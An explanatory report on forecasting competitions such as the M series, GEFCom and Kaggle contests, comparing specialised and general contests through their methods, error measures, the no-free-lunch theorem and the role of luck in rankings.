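# Do specialised forecasting competitions find methods that general ones miss?

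## Forecasting competitions and the question about specialised ones

In a forecasting competition, many people or teams forecast the same quantities, and the organisers compare the forecasts with what happened. Most competitions deal with time series, which are quantities recorded at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a city's hourly electricity use. Researchers treat the competitions as their nearest equivalent to laboratory experiments. The best-known ones, the M competitions, are named after Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher at the University of Nicosia. The first had seven participants, all of whom he knew and invited by telephone or post. The fifth, M5, ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and drew 8,229 participants from 101 countries, as Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) recount in *The future of forecasting competitions*.

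Some organisers of forecasting competitions collect data from many fields and look for the method that does best on average. Others take all their data from one industry, or even one company. Forecasters disagree about whether single-industry competitions find good methods that the broad ones miss.

### From data release to score

Suppose a shop has five years of monthly umbrella sales. The organisers publish all but the last two months, and entrants must forecast those two by a deadline. The last published figure is 133. One entrant forecasts 133 for both months, and another forecasts 129.5 for both. The organisers then reveal the true figures, 131 and 132, and measure each entrant's error. A real contest has hundreds or thousands of such series, and the entrant with the lowest average error wins.

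The forecast origin is the date from which an entrant forecasts. The umbrella contest has a single origin, as did M1, M3, M4 and M5. This means every method is tested on only one stretch of time, which may be unusual. Electricity use has strong daily, weekly and yearly cycles, so a method that does well in one week of March may do badly in August. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues count the single origin among M5's drawbacks.

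M6, a contest about financial assets, collected forecasts at twelve dates, four weeks apart, beginning in March 2022. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), who ran it, explain in *The M6 forecasting competition* that they had no data to conceal, because the prices to be forecast did not exist yet. This design required continued effort from the teams, and many submitted once or twice at the start and then stopped.

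### The methods

The naive forecast is that the next value will equal the last one, which is how the first entrant arrived at 133. It is a benchmark, a standard method that entrants should beat but often don't. Foresight (2025), a journal for practising forecasters, reported that surprisingly few participants beat it in VN1, a 2024 contest on retail sales.

Exponential smoothing starts from the previous forecast and corrects it by a fraction of the error. If Y is the actual value, F the forecast and α a number between 0 and 1, then

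Fₜ₊₁ = Fₜ + α(Yₜ − Fₜ)

The second entrant had forecast 128 for the month in which the shop sold 133. With α at 0.3, the new forecast is 128 + 0.3 × 5 = 129.5, a calculation that follows a worked example in Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*. Applied repeatedly, the formula makes the forecast a weighted average of all past values. The latest value has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. This simplest version gives the same forecast for every future month. Other versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, each with its own smoothing number.

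ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) forecasts a series from a weighted sum of its recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after replacing the values with the changes between them.

In their basic forms these methods use only the past values of the series. Gradient-boosted trees can also use explanatory variables, which are outside information such as temperature, price or holidays. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the day is on a weekend or the price is above five dollars, and gives one forecast for each group. The conditions can use any data the forecaster has, including last week's sales. Gradient boosting starts with a rough forecast, fits a small tree to its errors, adds part of that tree's output to the forecast, and repeats this many times with the errors that remain.

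A forecaster with many series also has to choose between local and global models. A local model is trained on one series, while a global model is trained on many at once, so its forecasts for a shop with a short history can draw on the histories of many other shops. The two best entries in M4 were global, even though the competition's series had no evident connection and did not cover the same dates.

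The last approach is combination, which takes a plain or weighted average of several forecasts. The average of 133 and 129.5 is 131.25, which is closer to the true 131 and 132 than either forecast alone, because one entrant was too high and the other too low. A large gain requires errors that offset each other in this way. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting*, an encyclopedic review of the field, that combination helps more when the methods differ enough that their errors don't move together. They also defend including exponential smoothing in combinations, since it is less prone than complex methods to overfitting, or mistaking noise in the past for a pattern.

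### How organisers score

The most familiar score is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For n forecasts,

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |Yₜ − Fₜ| / |Yₜ|

In the umbrella contest, the naive forecast has a MAPE of 1.1%, exponential smoothing 1.5% and their combination 0.4%. MAPE is common in business because it is easy to explain to a manager, but it works poorly on small numbers. If a shop sells one umbrella when the forecast was two, the error is 100%, and if it sells none, the formula divides by zero. Forecasting researchers therefore tend to prefer scaled errors, which divide each error by a benchmark such as the naive forecast's typical error on past data.

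Many contests now require quantiles as well as single numbers. A forecast of 140 for the 90% quantile means that the forecaster expects sales to come in at or below 140 nine times in ten. The usual score is the pinball loss. For a quantile q,

loss = q × (Y − F) if Y is at or above F, and (1 − q) × (F − Y) if Y is below F

Suppose a forecaster puts the 0.9 quantile of sales at 140. If sales turn out to be 131, the loss is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. If they turn out to be 149, the error is the same size but the loss is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Forecasters get the lowest average loss by stating the correct quantiles.

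The choice of score can decide the winner. Take a product that sells nothing on six days out of ten and ten units on each of the other four. A forecast of zero has an average absolute error of 4, and a forecast of four units has one of 4.8, so the forecast of zero wins. The average squared errors are 40 and 24, so on that score the forecast of four units wins. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, a 2026 study of 24 methods on data from an online marketplace, makes the general point that each measure favours forecasts aimed at a different target. So if a retail contest and an energy contest use different scores, their winners may differ for that reason alone.

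### Three types of contest

Makridakis, Fry and colleagues classify competitions by the breadth of their data. A generic competition, which this report calls general, uses series from several fields, usually recorded at different intervals, and the entrant with the best average across all of them wins. A specific, or specialised, competition uses data from one industry, one company or one type of quantity. A semi-specific competition stays within one field but includes tasks different enough to need different methods. Of the seventeen competitions they classify, four are general, ten are specialised and three are semi-specific.

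| Contest | Type | Data | Interval | Explanatory variables | Forecast origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 (2018) | General | 100,000 series from business, finance, industry, economics, demography and other fields | Yearly to hourly | None | 1 |
| GEFCom 2014, an energy contest | Semi-specific | 15 series: electricity demand and price, wind and solar power | Hourly | Yes, including weather | 15 |
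| M5 (2020) | Specialised | 30,490 series of product sales in ten Walmart stores | Daily | Prices, promotions, special days | 1 |

They see a trade-off between general and specialised contests. A general contest shows which practices hold up across diverse data, but its main findings may not apply to every field it covers. A specialised contest comes closer to a real company's problem, but its findings are hard to apply elsewhere. They doubt that M5's results would necessarily hold for a grocer in China in the same year, or even for another American grocer five years later. This leaves open whether two companies in the same industry are similar enough to share a best method.

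The table also shows that general contests have mostly used yearly, quarterly and monthly series with no outside information, while specialised ones have mostly used daily or hourly series, often in hierarchies of stores and products, with explanatory variables. Gradient-boosted trees therefore have far more information to use in M5 than in M4. If they do better in M5, the cause may be the prices and promotions, the daily records or the number of related series, rather than anything else about grocery data.

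### What the M6 organisers claimed

The claim about specialised contests comes from the end of the M6 paper, where Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues discuss future research. They observe that M1, M3 and M4 covered many fields and so could identify methods that are robust across settings, while M5 and M6 kept to retail and finance. They believe that a focus on single industries "will allow us to better identify the 'horses for the course'". The idiom comes from racing, where a horse that wins on one track may lose on another, and a 2014 forecasting paper had already used it in its title. The organisers suggest energy, pharmaceuticals and medicine as subjects for future contests.

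In their next sentence, they write that "generalist" competitions equally "push the boundaries of innovation", in the direction of "generic robust forecasting approaches". This wording comes from the October 2023 preprint of the article, which the *International Journal of Forecasting* published in its 2025 volume.

The organisers said they believed that specialised and general contests are good for different things, not that specialised ones are better. They offered no test of what either kind is good for. M6 could not have provided one, because all of its 100 assets were stocks or exchange-traded funds, so it could not show whether the best methods would have lost in another industry.

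Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since argued much more strongly for specialisation. They claim in *Position* that no single neural-network design can be the best in each field and also work well across all of them, and that researchers should stop trying to build one. Part of their evidence is that the leading entries in three contests did not use the general-purpose designs from the research literature, but all three contests were financial. Those designs may be poor at finance, or poor in general, but these contests cannot show that different industries need different methods.

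### Three questions

The organisers' sentence runs together several claims that could be true or false separately. Three questions pull them apart:

- Does the ranking of methods change between industries?
- Is the change large and stable enough to act on?
- Would a general contest that reported its results by industry have shown it anyway?

Testing whether rankings change between industries requires running the same methods on data from at least two of them and scoring the results the same way. Comparing the winners of separate contests is a poor substitute. In the forecasting contests cited in *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next* (2026), classical models combined with neural networks led in some and gradient-boosted trees led in others. The study concludes that the leading methods depend on the data, which is probably right. But "the data" includes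 the recording interval, the explanatory variables and the length of the histories as well as the industry, and the contests took place in different years, with different entrants and better software each time.

A change in ranking may also be too small to matter. The same study re-entered old contests in spatial prediction, where the task is to estimate a quantity, such as rainfall, at places where nobody measured it. On most leaderboards, methods with no spatial design came within a few percent of the winners, a gap too small for a single test set to detect. On several others, including some with very smooth data, they were far behind. A company deciding whether to build its own forecasting method needs to know which of these situations it is in. It also needs to know whether the winner would win again next year, which a contest with one forecast origin cannot show.

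The question about general contests bears most directly on how organisers should spend their time and prize money. Suppose method A has an average error of 10% on retail series and 4% on energy series, while method B has 8% and 7%. With equal weights, A wins the general contest with an average error of 7% to B's 7.5%. B is still the better choice for a retailer, and the organisers can show this without a separate retail contest by reporting the retail and energy errors separately.

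Such a breakdown can rank only the methods that people entered, using the information that the organisers supplied. M4 did not include shelf prices or wind forecasts, so entrants could not have shown the value of a method that relies on them. Entrants competing for the best average score also have little reason to spend weeks on a method that works only for hospital admissions. If specialised contests do find something that general ones miss, it probably comes from their inputs and from the effort that people put into a single problem.

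## The case for competitions within one industry

A general competition rewards the method with the lowest average error, so it can overlook a method that is excellent in one field. Suppose a contest covers energy, retail and finance, with the same number of series from each. Method G has an error of 10 in every field, while method E has errors of 7 in energy, 13 in retail and 12 in finance. G wins with an average of 10 against 10.7, although E's error in energy is 30% lower.

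If we add a retail specialist with errors of 12, 7 and 13, and a finance specialist with errors of 13, 12 and 7, each averages 10.7. So G wins again, although it is no longer the best method in any of the three fields.

The outcome also depends on how many series the organisers take from each field. If retail and finance supply equal numbers of series, E's average falls below 10 once energy supplies more than about 45% of the total. Fry and Brundage (2019), in *The M4 forecasting competition*, asked how M4's organisers had chosen their mix, in which 95% of the series were yearly, quarterly or monthly and only 0.4% were hourly. Both worked at Google, where they more often dealt with daily, hourly and five-minute data. If every series counts equally and typical errors are of similar size, a method that cut errors on M4's hourly series by 30% would improve its overall average by about 0.12%,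 and would rank below one that was 0.2% better on all the other series.

### What the general contests left out

A specialist method can also lose because the organisers did not supply the information it needs. The table compares the seventeen contests in the 2021 survey by Makridakis and colleagues.

| | 4 general | 3 semi-specific | 10 specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording interval | Mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly | Two monthly or slower, one hourly | Two hourly, six daily, two weekly |
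| With explanatory variables | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| With series in hierarchies or groups | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Run live | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Scored on decisions or costs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one general contest with explanatory variables was M2, which had only 29 series. M4's organisers sorted their series into microeconomics, macroeconomics, industry, finance, demography and "other". They had no separate category for medicine or energy, though some energy series may sit under "industry" or "other". The specialised contests covered shop and bakery sales, electricity, wind power, restaurant visits and web traffic, but not medicine.

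Part of the difference comes from how organisers build general contests. If they use public data, entrants who know the dates may be able to look up the answers. M4's organisers therefore withheld the dates, so entrants could not use holidays or the weather. A company that releases its own unpublished sales records can safely include the dates, prices and promotions.

M4's rules also excluded intermittent series, which are zero in some periods, as sales of a slow-moving product often are. In *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard (2020) examined six contests that used data from real companies and websites, and found that in four of them more than 98% of the series were intermittent to some degree. A retailer with thousands of slow-moving products could learn little from M4 about forecasting their sales.

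Fry and Brundage think such omissions may have changed which methods won. Classical time-series methods did better in M4, while machine learning did better in a Kaggle contest of the same period on daily visits to 145,000 Wikipedia pages, where the series were more random and less seasonal. Fry and Brundage also suspect that machine learning lagged in the M competitions because entrants had no outside information to use. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the survey, which Fry later co-wrote, lists no explanatory variables for the Wikipedia contest either. The daily interval, the noisier data or the links between pages may have mattered more.

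These comparisons show that general contests covered a narrow range of data, but not that data fall into groups by industry. Bojer and Meldgaard compared the six contests on features such as trend, seasonality and randomness, and found that they grouped mainly by how detailed the data were. Weekly sales of Walmart departments resembled daily sales of whole drugstores and daily visits to restaurants. Daily sales of single products at Walmart resembled those at Corporación Favorita, a grocery chain. The two Walmart data sets resembled each other less than they resembled the data from other companies.

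### Decisions and subject knowledge

Companies use forecasts to make decisions, and a more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better decision. *Forecasting competitions*, a textbook chapter on how to run such contests, gives an example in which two methods forecast demand of 700 and 900 units, and actual demand is 600. The forecast of 700 is more accurate, but if the factory can only build in batches of 1,000, it builds 1,000 either way, and any money the company spent on the better forecast is wasted.

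The reverse can happen too. If demand is 950 and the forecasts are 990 and 1,010, the errors are similar in size, but a manager who trusts the second forecast will order two batches of 1,000 units and have more than 1,000 left over.

An industry contest can score forecasts by their practical consequences, because its entrants face the same kind of decision. For a retailer, organisers could count the cost of holding stock and the number of customers who find an empty shelf. For data centres, Fry and Brundage report that Google builds capacity for the 95th percentile of forecast demand or higher, and that for some of this planning the upper quantiles often matter more than the central forecast. A contest that mixes birth rates with company profits and factory output has no common consequence to measure, so its organisers use statistical error instead.

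This is still mostly an argument about what specialised contests could do. None of the ten in the survey scored decisions or costs. The later M6 was the first M competition to do so. Makridakis and colleagues asked each team for investments as well as forecasts and scored the risk-adjusted returns. Across all teams, success at forecasting was almost unrelated to success at investing.

The M6 organisers give another reason to run contests live. A live contest has no past data to hide, so its organisers can name each series. Entrants can then use what they know about the subject, and the contest can test that knowledge as well as technical skill.

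In *Should We Redesign Forecasting Competitions?*, Armstrong (2001) had made a similar request after M3. He argued that forecasters add more value when they know something about what they are forecasting, and that organisers should describe each series in a form that entrants can easily use. M2, a general contest, had already run in real time and let forecasters use such knowledge, but they did not. Armstrong thought this was perhaps because they had no systematic way to do so. The M6 organisers suggest that the forecasters may not have had a fair chance either, because M2's organisers had disguised confidential company figures by multiplying them. M2 is therefore weak evidence against the value of subject knowledge.

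### The no-free-lunch theorem

Tao Hong, an organiser of the GEFCom energy contests, says the best model, technique or software for forecasting electricity demand depends on the data, the business's needs and the system in which the model will run. He rejects the belief that one true model generates the data and that the forecaster's job is to find it, which he thinks is why people often ask him for the best method. He recommends a method to a client only after studying the client's situation, and he wants researchers to run many comparisons on shared data with shared benchmarks.

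Hong also mentions the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *GRATIS* (2019), a paper on generating artificial time series, also cites the theorem to support the view that no method is best for every type of series. If the theorem proved that, it would be a strong argument against looking for one best method across all fields.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with a breakfast example. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories. The table compares two rules: guessing "tasty" every day, and the naive forecast with "tasty" as the first guess.

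| History | Wrong guesses, always "tasty" | Wrong guesses, naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Each of the 128 possible rules gets exactly half of its guesses wrong across the eight possible histories. It is right every day in one history, wrong on one day in three histories, wrong on two days in three others, and wrong on all three days in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, no rule does better on average than tossing a coin.

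Wolpert proved that all methods of learning from examples have the same expected error on cases they have not seen, when averaged over every possible relationship between inputs and outcomes with equal weight on each. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a counterpart for methods that search for the best solution to a problem. A method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the rest. In a later paper, *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, they conclude that people need to exploit knowledge specific to their problem, which seems to support specialised contests.

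The theorem gives only weak support because it depends on weighting all eight histories equally. If they are equally likely, yesterday's oatmeal carries no information about today's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that averaging in this way amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything from experience. But forecasters work with series that have trends and repeat every day, week or year. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives evidence of similar regularity across machine learning. Computers can greatly compress real data sets by exploiting their patterns, but can hardly compress data drawn at random from all the possibilities. The paper also reports that the built-in preferences of convolutional networks, best known for recognising images, are useful even for tables of data unrelated to images. A method can therefore be useful well outside its original field.

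The theorem also helps neither side, because giving all possible problems equal weight would make specialised and general contests equally useless. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a scientist who picks the method with the lowest error on held-back data with one who picks the method with the highest. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. With the same equal weighting in forecasting, a company could adopt the method that came last in a contest and expect the same results as from the winner. Wolpert does not recommend abandoning contests. He writes that the theorem in no way implies that all problems are equally likely, and that nobody disputes the assumption behind testing on held-back data.

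Wolpert's more useful point is that a method does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems people actually give it. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it, and have presumably ended up with methods that suit the routes they care about. Years of contests on forecasting electricity demand might likewise produce methods that suit that task. This is a reason to expect that work on one kind of problem will produce better methods for it, but it leaves open whether forecasting for one industry counts as one kind of problem.

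Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that does not need equal weights. They argue that for any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Such situations might follow the borders between industries, but they might equally occur inside every industry or never occur in practice.

### Contests inside one company

Hong's answer supports going beyond industry contests to the most specialised kind, held by a single company. If the best model depends on a company's own data, needs and computer systems, the company should hold a contest on that data. The textbook chapter describes how to do this.

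A company designing a competition starts with the decision that the forecast has to support, because that determines the recording interval, how far ahead to forecast and how to score the entries. Then it collects data that resemble its daily work, including the outliers. If it will forecast thousands of products, it should include thousands in the competition. With only 20, the entrants would adjust each model by hand, which they could not do in normal operation. If sales depend on the weather, the entrants should receive the weather forecasts available at the time, not the weather that followed. Otherwise, the models that use weather will look better than they are.

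The company holds back its latest data and tests forecasts made from several starting points. With 24 months of history, it could make three-month forecasts from the end of months 18, 19, 20 and 21, which gives twelve forecasts per product instead of three. It should also look at the worst failures, since a few very large ones can make staff stop trusting a system that is good on average. Running time, the cost of expert tuning and ease of explanation also matter, the last because managers are more likely to ignore forecasts from methods they find hard to understand. On this last point the chapter cites a 1982 paper by P. F. Taylor and M. E. Thomas with the subtitle "Horses for courses", an idiom the M6 paper used four decades later.

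An in-house contest avoids the problem of carrying results from one company to another, because the winning method only has to keep working on the same company's future data. But the company can only test methods that its staff, consultants or software vendors think of, and few companies could attract nearly as many participants as M5 did. Kaggle's business contests fall in between, since a company supplies its own data and a prize, and strangers compete to solve its problem. The M6 organisers invite companies to use the M competitions in this way.

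### Two objections

Some of the people who doubted that M5's results would hold for another grocer later recommended industry contests. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Petropoulos co-wrote the M6 paper and, with Fry, the 2021 survey, in which they wrote that the findings of specialised contests "cannot be generalized to other situations". If so, a method that does well in a contest on one grocer's sales can't be assumed to work for other grocers.

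This is not a problem for the company that supplied the data, which wants a method for itself, but it is a serious problem for the claim that contests can find the right method for an industry. Supporting that claim would take data from several companies, preferably in different countries and years. The survey recommends this kind of variety, and suggests adding other manufacturers from the same industry when one makes only a few products. Most past contests did not do this. Each of the six specialised contests on product or store sales used data from a single company, which was Walmart in three of them, so no single contest could show what works in retail.

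The other objection is that a general contest can report its results by field, which would show E's strength in energy. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, the M4 organisers' paper gives results for each field and recording interval as well as for the whole data set. This answers most of the complaint about averages.

Breaking down a general competition's results by field cannot evaluate methods that nobody entered or make up for data that the organisers left out. M4's fields were also broad, so a drug manufacturer learns little from a ranking for "industry". Narrower fields would contain fewer series, so luck would affect the ranking more.

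The survey proposes a forecasting "athlon" that would deal with several of these problems. Entrants would face several separate challenges, with a winner for each and an overall winner. One challenge might use only past values, another might add weather, prices and promotions, and a third might use intermittent series. Organisers could also build the challenges around one manufacturer's tasks, such as inventory, scheduling and cash flow. A specialist could then win its own event without beating G overall. M6 tried a version with separate prizes for two events, forecasting and investing. Its organisers later listed the separate prizes as a limitation because teams could concentrate on one event and ignore the other, but that would be an advantage for anyone looking for specialist methods.

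## The case for general competitions and robust methods

General competitions began as a way to settle an argument among statisticians. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested many forecasting methods on 111 series and presented the results to the Royal Statistical Society in London. Exponential smoothing beat the more sophisticated ARIMA models, and an average of several methods beat the individual methods in it. Some of the audience thought this impossible because they believed that each series followed one true model, and that a forecaster who identified it could not lose to a cruder method. The statistician Rob Hyndman recounts in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* that one critic, Chris Chatfield, blamed the analysts, who he said were "more at home with simple procedures".

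Makridakis responded with a larger contest, M1, in which experts ran their own methods. Its 1,001 series came from companies, industries, national economies and population statistics, and had different starting and ending dates. Entrants forecast 18 months ahead for the 617 monthly series, eight quarters for the 203 quarterly series and six years for the 181 yearly series. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) compared 24 methods, most of which ran automatically. Choosing an ARIMA model took an analyst more than an hour per series, so ARIMA and two other methods covered only a sample of 111 series.

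M1 had no outright winner, because the organisers used five measures of accuracy and the ranking of methods changed with the measure. On MAPE, the best single method was simple exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data, which means removing the usual seasonal pattern, smoothing what is left and putting the pattern back. A plain average of six methods did better than each of the six. A weighted average, with weights based on how well each method had fitted the past, did slightly worse than the plain one, probably because the weights were themselves estimated from short histories.

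Everette Gardner, a supply officer in the US Navy, did not accept the case for averaging. In his response to M1, published in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983), he noted that the average beat its components on MAPE and average rank but not on median error or squared error. He considered squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, the most important measure for managing stock. Two of the six methods made enough large errors to spoil the average. He also thought it unreasonable to maintain six methods for so small a gain, though cheap computing has since weakened that objection.

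### M3 and M4

M3, whose results Makridakis and Hibon published in 2000, had 3,003 series from business, finance, economics and demography. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, its organisers reached conclusions similar to those of the earlier contests, including that complex methods do not necessarily beat simple ones. Hyndman doubts that M3 supported this, since neither of its two best methods was obviously simple. One was ForecastPro, a commercial program that chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series. The other was the Theta method, which its inventors described in complicated terms. Hyndman and a colleague later showed that Theta was equivalent to a simple combination, the average of a straight-line trend and a form of simple exponential smoothing, but nobody knew this in 2000.

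M4, held in 2018, had 100,000 series, about a hundred times as many as M1. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on them. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a hybrid that fits exponential smoothing to each series and trains a neural network on many series together. His average error was almost 10% lower than that of the organisers' benchmark combination, a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of methods. None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat the benchmark combination, and only one beat Naive 2, the naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment.

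The three contests used different data and different error measures, so their published results do not show how much forecasting improved. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, therefore ran leading methods from each contest on the data of all three. For M4 they used the runner-up because they had its code. This method combines standard methods with weights that depend on the features of each series. The table gives the symmetric MAPE, which divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast.

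| Method | M1 data | M3 data | M4 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 runner-up | 14.4 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 15.3 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| Exponential smoothing, version chosen automatically | 15.6 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| ARIMA, version chosen automatically | 16.3 | 14.0 | 12.7 |
| Theta (M3) | 16.8 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Simple smoothing, seasonally adjusted (M1) | 15.4 | 13.9 | 12.8 |
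| Naive 2 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 13.5 |

M1's best method beat Naive 2 by 7% on M1's data, Theta beat it by 17% on M3's, and M4's runner-up beat it by 13% on M4's. Progress over the whole period looks modest, since the runner-up's error on M4's data is only about 8% lower than that of the best single method of 1982.

The average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA was more accurate than either component on all three data sets. On the study's two other measures, it was at least as good as the better component every time. Averaging needs no skill in choosing methods, so this is strong evidence for it as a default. But the contests may have favoured averaging. Makridakis and colleagues point out that entrants who did not know what each series was had less information for choosing a single model. They also note that choosing one method can beat combining several when one method dominates or when conditions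 are stable.

The table also shows that a method that wins one general contest may not do well on another's data. Theta was joint second on M3's data but came behind Naive 2 on M1's. The M4 runner-up led on all three datasets, although its designers had an advantage on the older data, which other researchers had been studying for years.

Of M1's main findings, the value of combining forecasts has held up best. Later contests also confirmed that the ranking of methods depends on the error measure and the forecast horizon. M4 reversed the finding that sophisticated methods are no more accurate than simple ones, since its two leading entries were far more elaborate than exponential smoothing. ARIMA also became more accurate after researchers found better ways to choose its settings automatically.

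The poor results for machine learning are now out of date. A 2006 follow-up contest used 111 of M3's monthly series and attracted more than 60 algorithms, none of which beat M3's original entrants. Hyndman attributed this to the length of the series, the longest of which had only 126 values, too few to train a good neural network. In a 2020 review, Makridakis and colleagues still found statistical methods clearly superior on mixed collections of series, but noted that Amazon had succeeded with neural networks trained on the sales histories of many related products. Gradient-boosted trees won M5 the same year.

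### Rankings by field and by recording interval

M1's organisers published some of their results by type of data. They compared the average ranks of four methods with that of seasonally adjusted simple smoothing, which did best on MAPE. A positive number in the table means that the method ranked better than simple smoothing. Holt's method is exponential smoothing with a trend, and Holt-Winters adds a seasonal pattern. The adaptive filter forecasts from recent values with weights that it keeps updating. The Bayesian method switches between several models as a series changes.

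| | Holt | Holt-Winters | Adaptive filter | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All series | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Yearly | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Quarterly | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| Monthly | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Companies | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Industries | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| National economies | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Demography | −0.34 | −0.20 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

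The organisers found no significant difference between the five methods over all 1,001 series. The breakdown by recording interval and field shows large differences in both directions. For each method, the gap between its best and worst recording interval is about twice the gap between its best and worst field. For example, Holt's figures span 1.19 across intervals and 0.72 across fields. The organisers attribute the yearly results to strong trends in many of those series, which simple smoothing ignores.

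The order of methods changed between fields, though by less than it changed between intervals. Differences in the fields' mix of intervals explain little of this change. The mix did vary, as 51% of the national series were yearly or quarterly, compared with 22% of the industry series. But if Holt's advantage depended only on the interval, it would range from about −0.07 to 0.04 across the four fields, and it actually ranged from −0.34 to 0.38.

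It is less clear that these fields resemble industries. Three of the four describe whether the numbers are totals for a company, an industry or a country. National totals are usually smoother than one firm's sales because ups and downs in different places cancel out. The organisers thought randomness was the main cause of the differences, with sophisticated methods gaining least on noisy data. Armstrong and Lusk doubted that categories such as "company" and "national" would prove useful, and suggested sorting series by how much change the forecaster expects or by how inaccurate the historical records are.

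Two methods in M1 also looked like specialists. Emanuel Parzen's method had a MAPE of 11.2% on national series and 18.4% on company series, while Rudolf Lewandowski's had 18.2% on national series and 13.7% on company series. If these differences were real, a company and a finance ministry should have chosen different methods, and a general competition had revealed this. But the comparison included only 35 national and 33 company series.

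### How much of a win is luck

Suppose a contest in one industry compares a specialist method with a general one, and the specialist is truly 2 points better. The contest covers a limited set of series over a limited time, so the measured gap varies around 2 points. If its standard deviation is 5 points, the specialist wins a single contest about 66% of the time, and the organisers recommend the wrong method the other 34%.

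Repeating the contest slowly raises the chance of picking the right method. The average gap over n independent tests has a standard deviation of 5/√n, so that chance is Φ(2√n/5), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Independent tests | Chance of naming the right method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 9 | 88% |
| 17 | 95% |

Adding more series to the same contest is a poor substitute for repeating it, because series from one company share the same holidays, price changes and recessions. If the gap on a single series has a standard deviation of s, and the gaps on any two series have a correlation of ρ, the average over n series has a standard deviation of

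s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the standard deviation across series, s, is 15 points, the standard error of the average is 1.5 points for 100 uncorrelated series (ρ = 0) and 0.15 for 10,000. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 5 points for 100 series and still 4.7 for 10,000. The best statistical argument for general competitions is that series from different fields, countries and years share fewer shocks, so their average depends more on the method and less on particular events, such as one company's unusual spring.

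However, this precision applies only to the average over all fields. If only 100 of a general contest's series concern energy, its ranking for energy is about as noisy as the ranking from a separate contest on the same 100. A noisy test is still useful. A company that adopts whichever of the two methods wins a single test will gain, on average, about 1.3 of the 2 points available, while one that always uses the general method will gain none.

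Real contests have far more than two entrants, so luck matters much more. Suppose 20 methods are equally good, and their measured scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 9 points better than the average entrant. Its expected lead in the next contest is zero. With 100 entrants, the winner's lead from luck alone would be about 12.5 points.

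If one of the 20 is truly 2 points better than the rest, it wins about one contest in ten, compared with the one in twenty expected with no advantage. Even if the organisers average the scores from 17 independent contests, it will finish first less than half the time. To find a specialist, organisers therefore need to repeat the test on new dates, or at least report how often each method finishes near the top. Makridakis and colleagues illustrate the role of luck with pilot trainees, whose excellent landings are usually followed by worse ones.

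Luck may also help explain why each M competition has had a different winner, a fact people often cite against the idea of one best method. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, asked 73 forecasting experts why the winners differed, and 17 replied. Of the reasons they gave, 44% concerned the data sets and 19% chance or miscellaneous factors. One of seven experts interviewed separately said that M5's top three or four entries were so close that slightly different random starting values might have changed the winner.

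The sample is small and consists of opinions, but a simple calculation supports the suggestion that chance plays a part. If the same 20 equally good methods entered three contests, there would be three different winners 86% of the time. A change of winner is therefore weak evidence that different data need different methods, even before allowing for new entrants and faster computers. One interviewed expert noted that M4's fourth-placed approach finished 47th among thousands in M5. This looks more like skill plus some luck than a method suited only to M4's data.

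Robust methods have an advantage even when they do not win. A company that averages several sound methods does not need to know which is best, so it avoids the risk of picking a winner that was only lucky. But it gives up the chance of the full gain from a specialised method that really is better.

### The Golden Rule and two exceptions

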